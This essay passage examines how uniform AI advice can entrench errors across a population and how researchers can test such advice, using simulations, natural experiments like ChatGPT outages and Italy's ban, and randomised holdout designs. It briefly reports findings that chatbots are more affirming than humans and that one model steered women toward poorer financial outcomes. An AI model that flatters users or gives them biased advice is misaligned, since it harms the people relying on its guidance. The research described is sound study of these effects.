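In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI cut an agent's success rate at learning for itself by a tenth, so after seven uses the rate had fallen by more than half. Agents who could reject bad answers did worse than they would have without this loss of skill. When they could also copy other agents, they gradually switched to doing that, even though it carried a larger penalty, and adaptation stayed high.

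Adding more AI systems doesn't solve the problem by itself. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulates three AI systems. One learns from agents that copied, another from agents that learned for themselves, and the third from everybody. Average adaptation still settled at 0.578. It rose well above this only when the researchers added a procedure for choosing among the sources, which again requires a way to tell which source is good.

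### How a population abandons the better option

A population can also settle on the wrong choice in a world that never changes, even if everyone reports their results honestly. Suppose an established career turns out well for 50 per cent of the people who enter it, and everyone knows this. A new career turns out well for 60 per cent, but nobody knows that yet. An adviser recommends the new career to everyone as long as at least half of the people who have tried it have done well, and otherwise recommends the established one. Everyone follows the advice.

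If the new career has an unlucky start, its record drops below half and the adviser stops recommending it. Nobody enters it after that, so its record never changes and the mistake is never corrected. How likely this is depends on how many people try the new career before the adviser starts using its record. The table assumes that people then choose one at a time and that each result is known before the next person chooses.

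| People who try the new career first | Chance that the adviser eventually drops it for good |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 3.5% |

The opposite mistake, overrating an option, corrects itself. If the new career turned out well for only 40 per cent, a lucky start would mislead the adviser for a while, but people would keep entering the career and their results would worsen its record. So an adviser that always follows the best record is much more likely to stay wrong about an option it steers people away from than about one it recommends.

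This asymmetry depends on everyone knowing how well the established career turns out. If they didn't, they might think a success rate of 40 per cent was normal and not see it as a warning. Similarly, someone in poor health at 60 who has only met people who followed the same advice might think poor health is normal at that age.

An adviser that starts out favouring the established career gives its users no reason to enter the new one. If an adviser with millions of users did give them a reason, thousands could enter the new career before anyone knew how it turned out, which would reduce the effect of early bad luck. Slow results would help a little, because the adviser couldn't drop the career based on the first ten people.

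Disagreement can give a population a reason to keep testing alternatives. In a 2010 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists chose between methods and saw the results of the colleagues they were in contact with. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the community agreed sooner but was more likely to agree on the worse method. With fewer contacts, a run of bad luck discouraged only some of the scientists, and the rest kept testing the better method long enough to show its value. People who consult an AI adviser that answers everyone from the same record are like the community in which everyone saw all the results.

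The disagreement has to be temporary to be useful. Wu and O'Connor warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that whatever keeps scientists using different methods can also stop them from agreeing quickly on one that works. Similarly, a family that distrusts all advice may preserve a valuable alternative, or it may keep doing something harmful long after everyone else has stopped.

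### Uniform, randomised and personalised advice

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin compare uniform advice, like that in the career example, with two alternatives. They simulate 100 research teams, each of which makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to tackle a problem, such as finding a new drug. The value of each decision depends on several of the others, so a team that changes one decision at a time can get stuck with a method that no single change would improve, even though a very different method would be better.

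In each round, a team copies its most successful neighbour, tries a change in its own speciality, or asks an AI tool about the ten decisions that involve computing. The team adopts a change only if its results improve. The table compares communities with and without the tool.

| What the AI recommends | Final performance | Variety of methods along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the computing methods of the most successful team | Better if the computing decisions are largely separate from the rest and teams use the AI moderately; otherwise little different or worse | About 25% lower on average |
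| Randomised: the computing methods of a random team from the top tenth | Better if the computing decisions are largely separate, even with heavy use; otherwise little different or worse | Lower |
| Personalised: the single change that would help this team most | Better in general, by varying amounts | Similar or slightly higher with light use |

Uniform advice helped a lot early on. By the end, teams that could judge only 5 of the 20 decisions for themselves still had a small advantage over similar teams without AI. But teams that could judge 15 had often fallen behind their counterparts without AI, because they had all settled on the same method before finding a better one. Someone who evaluated the AI after the first tenth of the simulation would have called it a success for both groups.

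The good results for personalised advice are consistent with the earlier point that personalisation does not restore overlap, because neither the teams nor the AI needs a comparison group in the simulation. Every team knows immediately how good its method is, and the personalised AI correctly identifies which change would improve it. An adviser on marriage would need a comparison group to learn what improves a marriage. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested a personalised AI that sometimes recommends a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But the teams could reject any change that didn't help, which spared them most of the harm from bad advice.

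### When advice repeats what people told it

In the models so far, people go wrong because too few of them investigate or try alternatives. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a population that can go wrong even though it never stops gathering evidence. Everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, they all take a new measurement with some random error and tell an AI what they now believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, which everyone then takes into account.

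Members of the population treat the AI's report as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier measurements, so they count those measurements twice. At the next step they report their inflated confidence to the AI, which combines it with everyone else's and sends the result back to everyone.

Whether the repetition fades or builds up depends on the quantity

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂,

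where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the quantity is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true number. If it is more than 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of information at each step. Random errors from the first few steps then outweigh everything that people measure later, and the whole population becomes confident of a wrong number. In simulations with the quantity at 1.1, Qiu and colleagues saw this happen every time.

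The threshold looks easy to cross if the AI becomes more confident with every user it hears from. With 100 people, both weights then only have to be slightly above 0.1, and with a million people, slightly above 0.001. If the AI instead gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), and so is about as confident as its average user, the quantity shrinks to λ₂. People then get stuck on a wrong number only if they trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Fact-checking, or an AI with sources of its own, would weaken the loop further, but Qiu and colleagues leave open by how much.

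They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on topics from an internet forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an authority that could see everyone's opinions, and on all four topics the group ended up near one extreme. The copies received no new facts, so the simulation shows how a group can come to agree, but not whether evidence could have changed the group's opinions.

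The researchers looked for the same pattern in a year of real ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward when new versions of the models arrived. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the losses were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and are not sure what caused the drops.

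Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give a different reason why a population might lose knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of their model, explains that AI can replace the information people would have gathered without adding to shared knowledge. If people cut back enough on their own efforts, shared knowledge can settle at a low level, and making the AI more accurate can leave them worse off. The appraisal cites, as partial evidence, a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, but it objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge.

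This model fits programming better than choices about how to live. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of solving a problem may leave nothing for others to read. When someone marries at 22 on a chatbot's advice, researchers can still record how the marriage goes, but they lack information about similar people who waited.

### Learning without experimenting on purpose

An adviser that always recommends what looks best and never experiments can still keep learning if its users differ enough from each other. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove this for an adviser with two options. For each new person, the adviser uses their characteristics to predict which option will suit them best, recommends that option, and updates its predictions based on the outcome.

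Suppose the adviser scores everyone's temperament from −1 (very shy) to 1 (very outgoing), with 0 for the average. It predicts that moving to the capital suits outgoing people and staying in the fishing town suits shy ones, and it advises them accordingly. If moving is actually bad for outgoing people, the most outgoing movers will fare worst, and the adviser will detect this from the movers alone and lower its predictions for outgoing people who move. If staying would suit them better, the data on stayers will show that too, because the least shy stayers will be doing best. The adviser will then start to change its recommendations, even though it has no data on outgoing people who stayed.

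For this to work with any number of characteristics, the population has to meet a condition that Bastani and colleagues call covariate diversity. Let X be a person's characteristics, written as a list of numbers, and let u be any list of weights for them. There must be a positive number λ₀ such that, for every u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

is at least λ₀. The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} picks out the people whose weighted sum of characteristics is zero or more. The adviser divides people in just this way when it recommends one option to those with a positive sum and the other to the rest. The smallest eigenvalue measures, roughly, how much the selected people vary in the respect in which they vary least. So the condition means that however the adviser divides the population, both groups contain enough people, and people who vary enough in every respect, to correct its predictions.

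When the condition and some more standard ones hold, the total loss from imperfect advice grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of people advised. The main term in this limit only doubles between the thousandth person and the millionth. No method can achieve a slower rate of growth, even by experimenting. Bastani and colleagues also cite tests by other researchers on 524 datasets, from fields including medicine and language. On more than 400 of them, always choosing what looked best beat a wide range of other algorithms.

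This seriously challenges the claim that uniform guidance prevents learning, but advice about how to live rarely meets the condition. The condition rules out one option being better for everybody by some fixed amount. Without it, the adviser might rate one option better for everyone, recommend only that option, and never get data on the other. Uniform guidance creates exactly this situation. For example, sleeping face down was more dangerous for babies in general, not just for those with certain characteristics. An adviser that rated it safer for all of them would have had no data on babies who slept on their backs.

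The proof also assumes that outcomes rise or fall with people's characteristics along a straight line, or along a curve whose general form is known. This lets the adviser use the trend among shy people to estimate what would happen to outgoing people who stay. If outgoing people who stay would be much lonelier than that trend suggests, the error may never be detected, because the lack of overlap leaves no data to check the assumption against.

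Other parts of the proof also fit life advice poorly. The adviser sees each outcome before it advises the next person, whereas a careers adviser may have to wait thirty years. The guarantee covers only two options, and people choose among hundreds of careers. With more options, or without covariate diversity, the adviser may still succeed, and Bastani and colleagues calculate a minimum probability that it will. This minimum is higher when luck affects outcomes less, when there are fewer options, and when more people have initially tried each option at random. Long-run wellbeing depends heavily on luck, people have many options, and few have tried any of them at random.

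Some everyday advice might come close to meeting the condition. For example, some students may remember more if they revise in the morning and others if they revise in the evening, and they find out within weeks. An adviser could also check whether it is still learning. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm that first recommends whatever looks best and tracks how varied the people choosing each option are. If they vary too little, it starts to experiment on purpose.

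### From simulated steps to years

A simulation can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and which of them it depends on. In the AI version of Rogers' paradox, letting agents recognise bad answers was enough to raise average adaptation, while lowering the penalty for using the AI had no effect. Researchers could therefore measure how often, and how soon, real people notice that a chatbot's advice is wrong.

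Simulations can't provide those measurements. Collins and colleagues chose a success rate of 66 per cent for illustration, and they urge caution in interpreting such simple models. Nobody knows the real values of the weights in the lock-in model, or whether people treat a chatbot's answer as independent of what they and others have told it.

The models also provide little information about how long errors last. Collins and colleagues ran their simulation for 200,000 steps to find where the population would settle. That is more than five centuries even if each step represents a day, and many times longer than people have farmed if each represents a year. A population could suffer from a mistake for several generations before reaching an equilibrium that looks harmless, or do well for just as long before reaching a bad one.

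## Testing guidance with the differences that remain

To find out whether advice is wrong, and how long the error lasts, someone has to study real people. The most reliable way is to assign the advice at random, but usually only the company that runs an AI adviser can do that. An outside economist or a health ministry has to look for differences that arise anyway. Some people never ask a chatbot, some start years later than others, and some ask on a day when the service is down.

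### A procedure without an experiment

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether AI advice to move to the capital is good for 25-year-olds. She could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the exact recommendation, the outcome that matters and how long that outcome takes to appear.
2. Decide what to compare the advice with, such as whatever people would have consulted without the chatbot.
3. Find something that led some people and not others to receive the advice, for reasons unconnected with how their lives would have gone.
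4. Check that it changed what people did. If equal shares of both groups moved, their wellbeing reveals nothing about moving.
5. Compare the groups in the years before. They need not have been equally happy, but their wellbeing should have been changing at the same pace.
6. Repeat the analysis where the advice can't have had any effect, for example on a date when nothing happened. If an "effect" appears there too, something else is producing it.
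7. Divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in choices, as with the islanders who lost their homes, and state which people the estimate describes.
8. Look for a second source of difference with other weaknesses, and see whether it gives the same answer.

Step 3 is usually the hardest. The table lists the main candidates.

| Source of difference | What it can show | What must be true | Signs of failure | As adoption spreads |
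|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who do not use AI | Effects over any period | Non-users are like users in other respects and don't get the advice second-hand | The groups were already diverging before AI arrived | Non-users become fewer and less typical |
| Staggered adoption | Effects that appear before the last group adopts, and later ones if people cannot revise the decision | The groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace | Outcomes diverge before adoption | Ends when the last group adopts, but can recur with new features |
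| Outages and national bans | Whether people rely on AI, and effects within hours or weeks | Nothing else happened at the same time, and few people found a substitute | Similar "effects" on ordinary days, or a rush to other tools | Weakens if other tools give the same advice |
| Changes of model or system prompt | Whether people follow the advice, and any rapid effects | Nothing else changed on that date | Outcomes also change among people who don't use the product | Survives |
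| Disagreement between products | Effects over long periods, if people keep using the same product | People don't choose a product for reasons related to the outcome | Users of the products already differed beforehand | Disappears if the products come to agree |

### What people would have consulted instead

The choice of baseline in step 2 can decide the result. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to the AI model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to the stranger. The other two activities did not reduce it, so the chatbot showed a benefit only when compared with them. In other experiments, people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates and vaccine safety ended up better informed than people who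 looked nothing up, but no better than people who searched the internet.

Tappin makes a similar point about the Stanford finding that chatbots are more affirming than humans. The humans in that comparison were mostly strangers on the internet or advice columnists. Someone who has quarrelled with a colleague would more likely talk to a spouse or a friend, who might be at least as flattering as the chatbot.

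An investigator who wants to know whether releasing a chatbot does good should compare it with whatever people would have used otherwise. If she wants to know whether its advice to move is right, she should compare people who moved with similar people who stayed, whoever advised them. Suppose, as an invented example, that moving lowers wellbeing by 0.2 and that 80 per cent of people who ask the chatbot move. If they would otherwise have asked their parents, 30 per cent would have moved, so the chatbot lowers their average wellbeing by 0.10. If they would otherwise have used a search engine whose results also favour moving, 75 per cent would have moved, so the chatbot lowers it by only 0.01. The advice is equally bad in both cases, but in the second the investigator would probably miss the harm if she studied only the effect of access to the chatbot.

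Widespread adoption also changes the alternatives to AI guidance. Tappin notes that the friend someone would have called may be busy using a chatbot herself. She may also pass on what it told her. Researchers could preserve a baseline by recording now what people consult before big decisions. Tappin suggests borrowing methods such as time-use diaries from research on what social media displaced. The problem also arises in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead someone to take a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that settles what "otherwise" means.

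### People who do not use AI

IBTimes UK's *More Women Are Turning to AI for Financial Advice* cites a Lloyds Banking Group index in which 56 per cent of British adults had used AI to manage money within a year. The other 44 per cent are still numerous enough to compare with users, but the comparison is difficult because the two groups differ in other ways, much as people who reject guidance differ from those who follow it.

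One remedy is to compare users with similar non-users. Market Business News' *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* describes a study of a Chinese shopping platform that gave sellers AI tools in 2024. The researchers compared small firms that adopted the tools with matched firms that did not, and estimated that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent. This assumes that, without the tools, sales at both groups of firms would have changed in the same way.

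Sellers on one platform also compete for customers. If adopters took some of their orders from non-adopters, the comparison exaggerates the gain, and much of it would vanish if everybody adopted. Similarly, if chatbot advice leads many more students into computer science, the extra graduates may lower pay for programmers who never consulted a chatbot. Comparing programmers who did with those who didn't would miss that loss.

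A closer match is sometimes available within a single firm. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* describes a comparison of AI-driven hedge funds with other funds under the same management. The AI funds earned about 0.35 percentage points more a month, a gap that differences between firms cannot explain. But this advantage faded after 2017 for early and late adopters alike, so even a sound estimate from the early years would have been a poor guide to later ones.

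The group of users can also change during a study. FactSet, a financial data provider, added AI to its service in 2023. Klement, in *The upside of AI for investment analysis*, finds that reports by analysts who cited FactSet then came to use about 26 per cent more sources, with other analysts' reports as the comparison. But the share of all reports that cited FactSet also rose, from roughly 25 to 50 per cent. Klement thinks existing subscribers were using it more often. Even so, many reports in the later FactSet group would previously have been in the comparison group. An investigator can avoid this by grouping people by what they used before the AI arrived and keeping those groups fixed.

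### Staggered arrival

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and then spread to other American colleges in stages. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges and combined the dates with an existing survey of students' health. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job.

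The colleges that got Facebook first were not typical, but the method allows for lasting differences between colleges. It assumes only that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed at the same pace at all of them. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health at the early colleges had been diverging from the others before Facebook arrived. If Facebook had opened to every college on the same day, they could only have compared mental health before and after that day.

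The study could not follow the effect for long, because the comparison ended when the last colleges got Facebook. But when advice is about a decision that people make once, a short gap in arrival can leave a difference that lasts for decades. Suppose an AI adviser reaches region A in 2027 and region B in 2030, and people decide at 25 whether to move to the capital. The table gives invented averages for their wellbeing at 55.

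| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Turned 25 in 2024–26, before either region had the adviser | 7.00 | 6.60 |
| Turned 25 in 2027–29, when only region A had it | 6.93 | 6.63 |
| Change | −0.07 | +0.03 |

People in region A are happier throughout, so comparing the regions directly would make the advice look good. Economists instead compare the change in each region, a method called difference-in-differences. Wellbeing in region B rose by 0.03 for unrelated reasons, and without the advice it should have risen by the same amount in region A. It fell by 0.07 there, so the adviser's effect was −0.07 − 0.03 = −0.10. If the advice raised the share who moved by 50 percentage points, the effect of moving is −0.10 divided by 0.5, or −0.2.

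The contrast is again weaker if people can delay the decision until the adviser reaches region B. A factory closure in one region would also distort the result. The investigator would need more regions to address this, since surveying more people in the same two would not help.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to much of the world at once, so its arrival offers few comparisons of this kind. But schools and employers adopt AI tools in different years, and companies often introduce new features in some countries first. Researchers can use these differences thirty years later only if someone records the dates and what people chose at the time.

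### Outages and national bans

An outage is a better natural experiment than adoption because users don't choose when it happens. In the study of 21 ChatGPT outages described earlier, Xiaoxue He checked whether something else could explain why small investors traded less. They still traded less during outages on days without company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

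He also used the outages to judge the quality of people's decisions. When ChatGPT was working, share prices tended to fall further in the few minutes after heavy selling by small investors, then recover over the next few days, which suggests that the investors had overreacted. The pattern weakened during outages, and He found no such pattern for buying. So an outage can help test whether decisions made with AI are good, at least when the consequences appear within a week.

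Bans last longer. On 31 March 2023 the Italian government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until the government lifted the ban about four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares programmers in Italy with programmers in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. Studying both the loss and return of access makes a coincidence less likely, because another cause would have to appear and disappear on the same dates. The comparison still assumes that programmers in the three countries are similar enough and that they report their locations accurately.

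Studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT show how hard it is to interpret a short interruption. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce some output in the two business days after the ban. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down, but two days of data cannot show how they would have fared after a year without it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) concludes that any disruption was short-lived and that programmers in Italy quickly returned to their previous output. They may not have needed ChatGPT, or they may have soon regained access to it. Italians made more use of virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and this tentatively suggests that programmers regained access.

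Bans and outages rarely affect big decisions, because most people can postpone deciding, but a deadline would prevent that. Chinese students, for instance, have only a short period to submit the university applications that Qwen's agent helps them plan. If the agent failed in one province during that period, some students would choose a different subject and live with the result for decades.

Even then, researchers would need a lot of students. Suppose the failure changed the choices of 6 in every 100 applicants, and the subject that the agent usually recommends lowers wellbeing at 55 by 0.2. If wellbeing again has a standard deviation of 2, comparing 50,000 affected applicants with 50,000 others would estimate that harm with a standard error of 0.21, about as large as the harm itself. With a million applicants on each side, the standard error would be 0.05. Something else peculiar to that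 province could still bias the estimate, so researchers would want failures in several provinces.

### Changes to an adviser and differences between advisers

Developers often replace a chatbot's model or rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each user's question. If the new version gives different advice, an investigator can compare people who asked just before the change with people who asked just after. Users have little chance to choose which version they get, especially if nobody announces the change. This source of difference would remain even if everyone used the same chatbot, and having more users would make the comparison more precise.

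To use such changes, the investigator has to know when the advice changed. She could put the same questions to the main chatbots every week and keep the answers, which would cost little. If only one product changed, she could compare its users with users of the others to account for whatever else was happening at the time. For outcomes that take a long time to appear, she could follow people who made an irreversible choice in the last months of the old version and compare them with people who made one in the first months of the new version.

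Researchers can also compare people whose AI products give different advice. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 types of investor. Larger models were more sensitive to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones, so two similar investors could receive different advice depending on which model their product uses. The comparison is fairer when someone else, such as an employer, chooses the product, because a cautious investor might choose a cautious product. Researchers can then use differences between employers' choices as they use differences between doctors' preferred drugs. But the products may also differ in their other advice, which could affect wellbeing too. The comparison is also of little use where products agree, as they mostly do about index funds.

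One product can also give two people different advice because they word their questions differently. In the financial advice simulation mentioned earlier, IBTimes UK reports, prompts written by women led to $59,890 less wealth at 60 than prompts written by men, although the simulated people were in identical circumstances. Women's prompts focused more on debt and safe deposits, and the model recommended fewer shares in response. In real data, a researcher could not easily separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the worries that prompted it.

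Rounding might provide a cleaner difference. In the same simulation, 31 per cent of the saving rates the model recommended were multiples of ten. If the recommended rate is 10 per cent for one person and 20 per cent for another with a slightly higher income, two similar people receive very different advice. A researcher could compare people on either side of such an income threshold even if everyone followed the advice exactly. The researcher would first have to show that a chatbot's advice jumps at particular incomes.

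### Investors who asked an AI assistant

Baldinger used two of these sources of difference in a study of how American investors respond to AI advice. Mezzi, a wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, gave her anonymised data. The data include about 70,000 questions, the assistant's answers and what each investor then bought. They also cover accounts that customers held elsewhere and had linked to the platform, so they can include purchases made through other brokers. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and reports no financial interest in it.

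*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) gives further details of the study, though Gupta is Baldinger's doctoral supervisor and so not an independent source. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5 per cent of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18 per cent of its answers. One Vanguard fund, VTI, which tracks the whole American stock market, made up 54 per cent of its recommendations.

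Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36 per cent of the answers that recommended a purchase. This measure is better than asking people what they did, but it includes purchases they would have made anyway. The rate also depends on what counts as following the advice. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of another AI investment adviser, whose customers invested in only about 10 per cent of the portfolios it recommended. Buying a whole portfolio is a bigger step than buying one fund, and customers could ask for several versions before choosing one.

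To estimate how much the assistant changed people's behaviour, Baldinger first compared investors before and after they started using it, and used those who had not yet started to estimate what would have happened without it. This comparison produced the 7.6-point rise mentioned earlier in index funds' share of new purchases, from about a third. According to Gupta, the two groups' shares had not been diverging before adoption, and the adopters' share rose in the month they started and was still higher nine months later.

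The lack of earlier divergence is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. An investor might resolve on New Year's Day to stop gambling on shares, open the assistant that afternoon and buy an index fund the next morning. Her earlier purchases would show no trend towards funds, so the assistant would appear to have caused the switch.

The platform then created a second comparison by rewriting its system prompt in December 2025 to encourage recommendations of specific investments and reversing the change in January 2026.

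| | Answers recommending a specific purchase | Funds' share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 18% | |
| With the new prompt | 33% | rose by 8 points |
| After the reversal | 6% | fell by 8 points |

This is stronger evidence that people follow the advice, because the platform, not the investors, chose the dates. Investors who had resolved to be more prudent would not all have done so in December and then changed their minds in January. The change also altered what the assistant recommended to people who already had access to it, whereas adoption might have changed behaviour simply by making people pay more attention to their savings.

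Seasonal habits are another possible explanation, since many American investors sell losing shares in December for tax reasons and may put the money into funds. Data on purchases in the previous December, or by customers who didn't use the assistant, would help test this. The size of the response is also a little puzzling, because the funds' share moved by 8 percentage points both when recommendations rose by 15 points and when they later fell by 27. If purchases had followed recommendations in proportion, the share would have fallen by about 14 points.

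Baldinger estimates that adopting the assistant was worth 43 basis points a year to the average investor, or $430 on a portfolio of $100,000, and 101 basis points to investors with the least diversified portfolios. These figures are reductions in "return loss" (the extra return an investor could expect from a better diversified portfolio with the same risk), not extra money that investors earned. The calculation therefore assumes that diversification pays. Economists have good reasons to believe that, but a study based on this assumption could not show that the advice was wrong.

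Neither comparison shows how investors will fare decades later. Later adopters leave the comparison group as soon as they start using the assistant, and those who never adopt may be unusual. The prompt change lasted only a few weeks. A researcher in 2055 could look up the people who asked for advice in December 2025, but one month's purchases are such a small part of a lifetime's saving that the difference would be very hard to detect. MIT Sloan reports that many simulated investors who followed AI advice had more than $1 million by retirement, but that result depends on what the researchers assumed about future wages and markets.

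Investment advice is nevertheless one of the easier kinds to check, because anyone can look up how an investment performed even if nobody followed the recommendation to buy it. There is no record of how a marriage would have gone if the couple had taken the advice to wait. Moss, Wegner and Zechman looked at how portfolios performed after customers had turned them down. Swedroe reports that, over periods of up to two quarters, these portfolios gave better returns for their risk than the ones customers bought.

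## Varying the advice on purpose in order to learn

An outside investigator depends on accidents such as outages, but the company that runs an AI adviser can decide who hears what. It can therefore create comparison groups that aren't limited to people who happened to reject the advice. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that interferes least. Each example assumes that the adviser would otherwise tell every 25-year-old with a job offer in the capital to move.

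| Design | What the 25-year-olds hear |
|---|---|
| Unranked options | All of them hear the case for moving and the case for staying, without a recommendation |
| Holdout group | Nearly all hear that they should move, but a randomly chosen few get no recommendation |
| Randomised advice | If the evidence is balanced, chance decides whether each person hears "move" or "stay" |
| Planned diversification | A set share hear "move" and the rest hear "stay", even if the adviser leans towards one of them |
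| Exploring recommender | Some hear a recommendation that the adviser is only trying out, and they can't tell it from the others |

### Listing options without ranking them

An adviser that sets out the case for each option and leaves the decision to the user deceives nobody and withholds only its opinion. People will probably still choose differently, but their choices will depend on their temperaments and problems, as they did before anyone had an AI adviser, so comparisons between people who chose differently will be just as confounded.

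The adviser could help by randomly choosing half of its users to read about the option of moving before the option of staying, and reversing the order for the rest. If people lean towards the option they read first, the order will change some of their choices for reasons unrelated to who they are. Researchers could then use the order as economists used the lava on the Westman Islands. However, the order may have too little influence. In the film experiment described earlier, the order of the catalogue had almost no effect on how distinctive people's choices were.

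Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, tested a similarly light intervention. His website invited people struggling with a decision to settle it with a virtual coin toss. Before the toss, each visitor saw a randomly chosen fact. People thinking of quitting their job read either that job openings had risen by nearly 70 per cent since 2009, or that workers who dislike their jobs report lower wellbeing than the unemployed. Which fact people read made no statistically significant difference to what they did. Small differences in what people read may change too few decisions for researchers to learn from them. However, the result doesn't show that information has no influence, because both facts favour quitting.

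Some people also need more than a list. A parent who asks how to lay a baby down to sleep should get a clear answer, because doctors now know which position is dangerous.

### Holding back advice from a few people

With a holdout group, nearly everyone still gets the adviser's best recommendation. The few who don't are picked at random, so they resemble everyone else, unlike people who choose to ignore the advice.

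The bail trial in Dane County is the closest real example. Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether the algorithm's recommendations made the judge's decisions more accurate. As with the New York judges, nobody could observe how the people the judge demanded bail from would have behaved without it. But the trial randomly assigned which cases came with a recommendation, so the cases with and without one should have included about the same share of people who would have behaved well.

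Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 arrested people would behave well if released without bail, and that the judge releases 600 of them when given the recommendation and 620 when not. The recommendation then causes 20 unnecessary demands for bail. Researchers can calculate that difference by comparing how many released people behaved well in each case, even if they never learn that the total was 700.

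In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, largely by requiring bail from people who would not have reoffended. If the recommendations had not been withheld in some cases, the county might have kept assuming that they helped.

The people arrested did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation, so the recommendation could affect them only through the judge's decision. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own life hears the advice herself, and the conversation may cheer her up whatever the chatbot recommends. So the holdout group should have the same kind of conversation, but without the recommendation.

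In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and the control group's version had no personal information.

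How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because they kept using it and less because of personalisation. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have credited personalisation with these changes. Personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice, but the effects depended on its type.

This experiment shows that researchers can randomly vary how a chatbot handles personal matters for longer than a single session. But five days is short, and none of the study's five research questions was about whether the advice improved anyone's relationships.

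A study of such a question would have to be much larger, because advice often doesn't change people's choices. Suppose again that moving lowers wellbeing by 0.2. If the advice to move changes everybody's choice, the people who receive it will be 0.2 worse off on average than the holdout group. If it changes the choice of only 20 per cent, the groups will differ by 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. To detect a difference one-fifth as large, researchers need a standard error one-fifth as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so they need 25 (5²) times as many people.

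In general, if the advice changes the choices of a share c of people, the study needs 1/c² times as many people as it would if the advice changed everyone's choice. The table shows how many people each of two equal groups needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm.

| Share of people whose choice the advice changes | Sample compared with full obedience | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
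| 100% | 1 × | 1,570 |
| 50% | 4 × | 6,300 |
| 20% | 25 × | 39,000 |
| 11.1% (as with Levitt's coin, for important decisions) | 81 × | 127,000 |
| 5.6% (as with the judge in Dane County) | 319 × | 500,000 |

Few academics could recruit 39,000 people for each group, but a large AI company easily could. If a million of its users faced this decision, it could withhold the advice from 2 per cent of them, or 20,000 people. That would be enough at 20 per cent, because the group receiving the advice would be so large that it would add hardly any uncertainty to the comparison.

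But people in the holdout group can ask another chatbot. If that happens often enough to halve the share of people whose choice the advice changes, from 20 to 10 per cent, the company needs four times as many people. So a holdout group becomes less useful as different companies' chatbots give more similar advice.

### Consent and the dislike of experiments

Akbulut and colleagues took several steps to protect their participants. An ethics board reviewed the study. A pilot with 119 people showed that the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers changed its instructions before the main study. After the study, they told all participants which version they had used and why, and offered to delete their data permanently.

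A company that holds back advice from 20,000 people may be reluctant to ask them first, because asking would attract a particular kind of person, and people who know that a recommendation is being withheld can get it elsewhere. As a compromise, the company could ask all users in advance whether they would take part in such comparisons, and draw both groups from those who agree. The comparison would then be fair, but it would describe only people who agree to take part.

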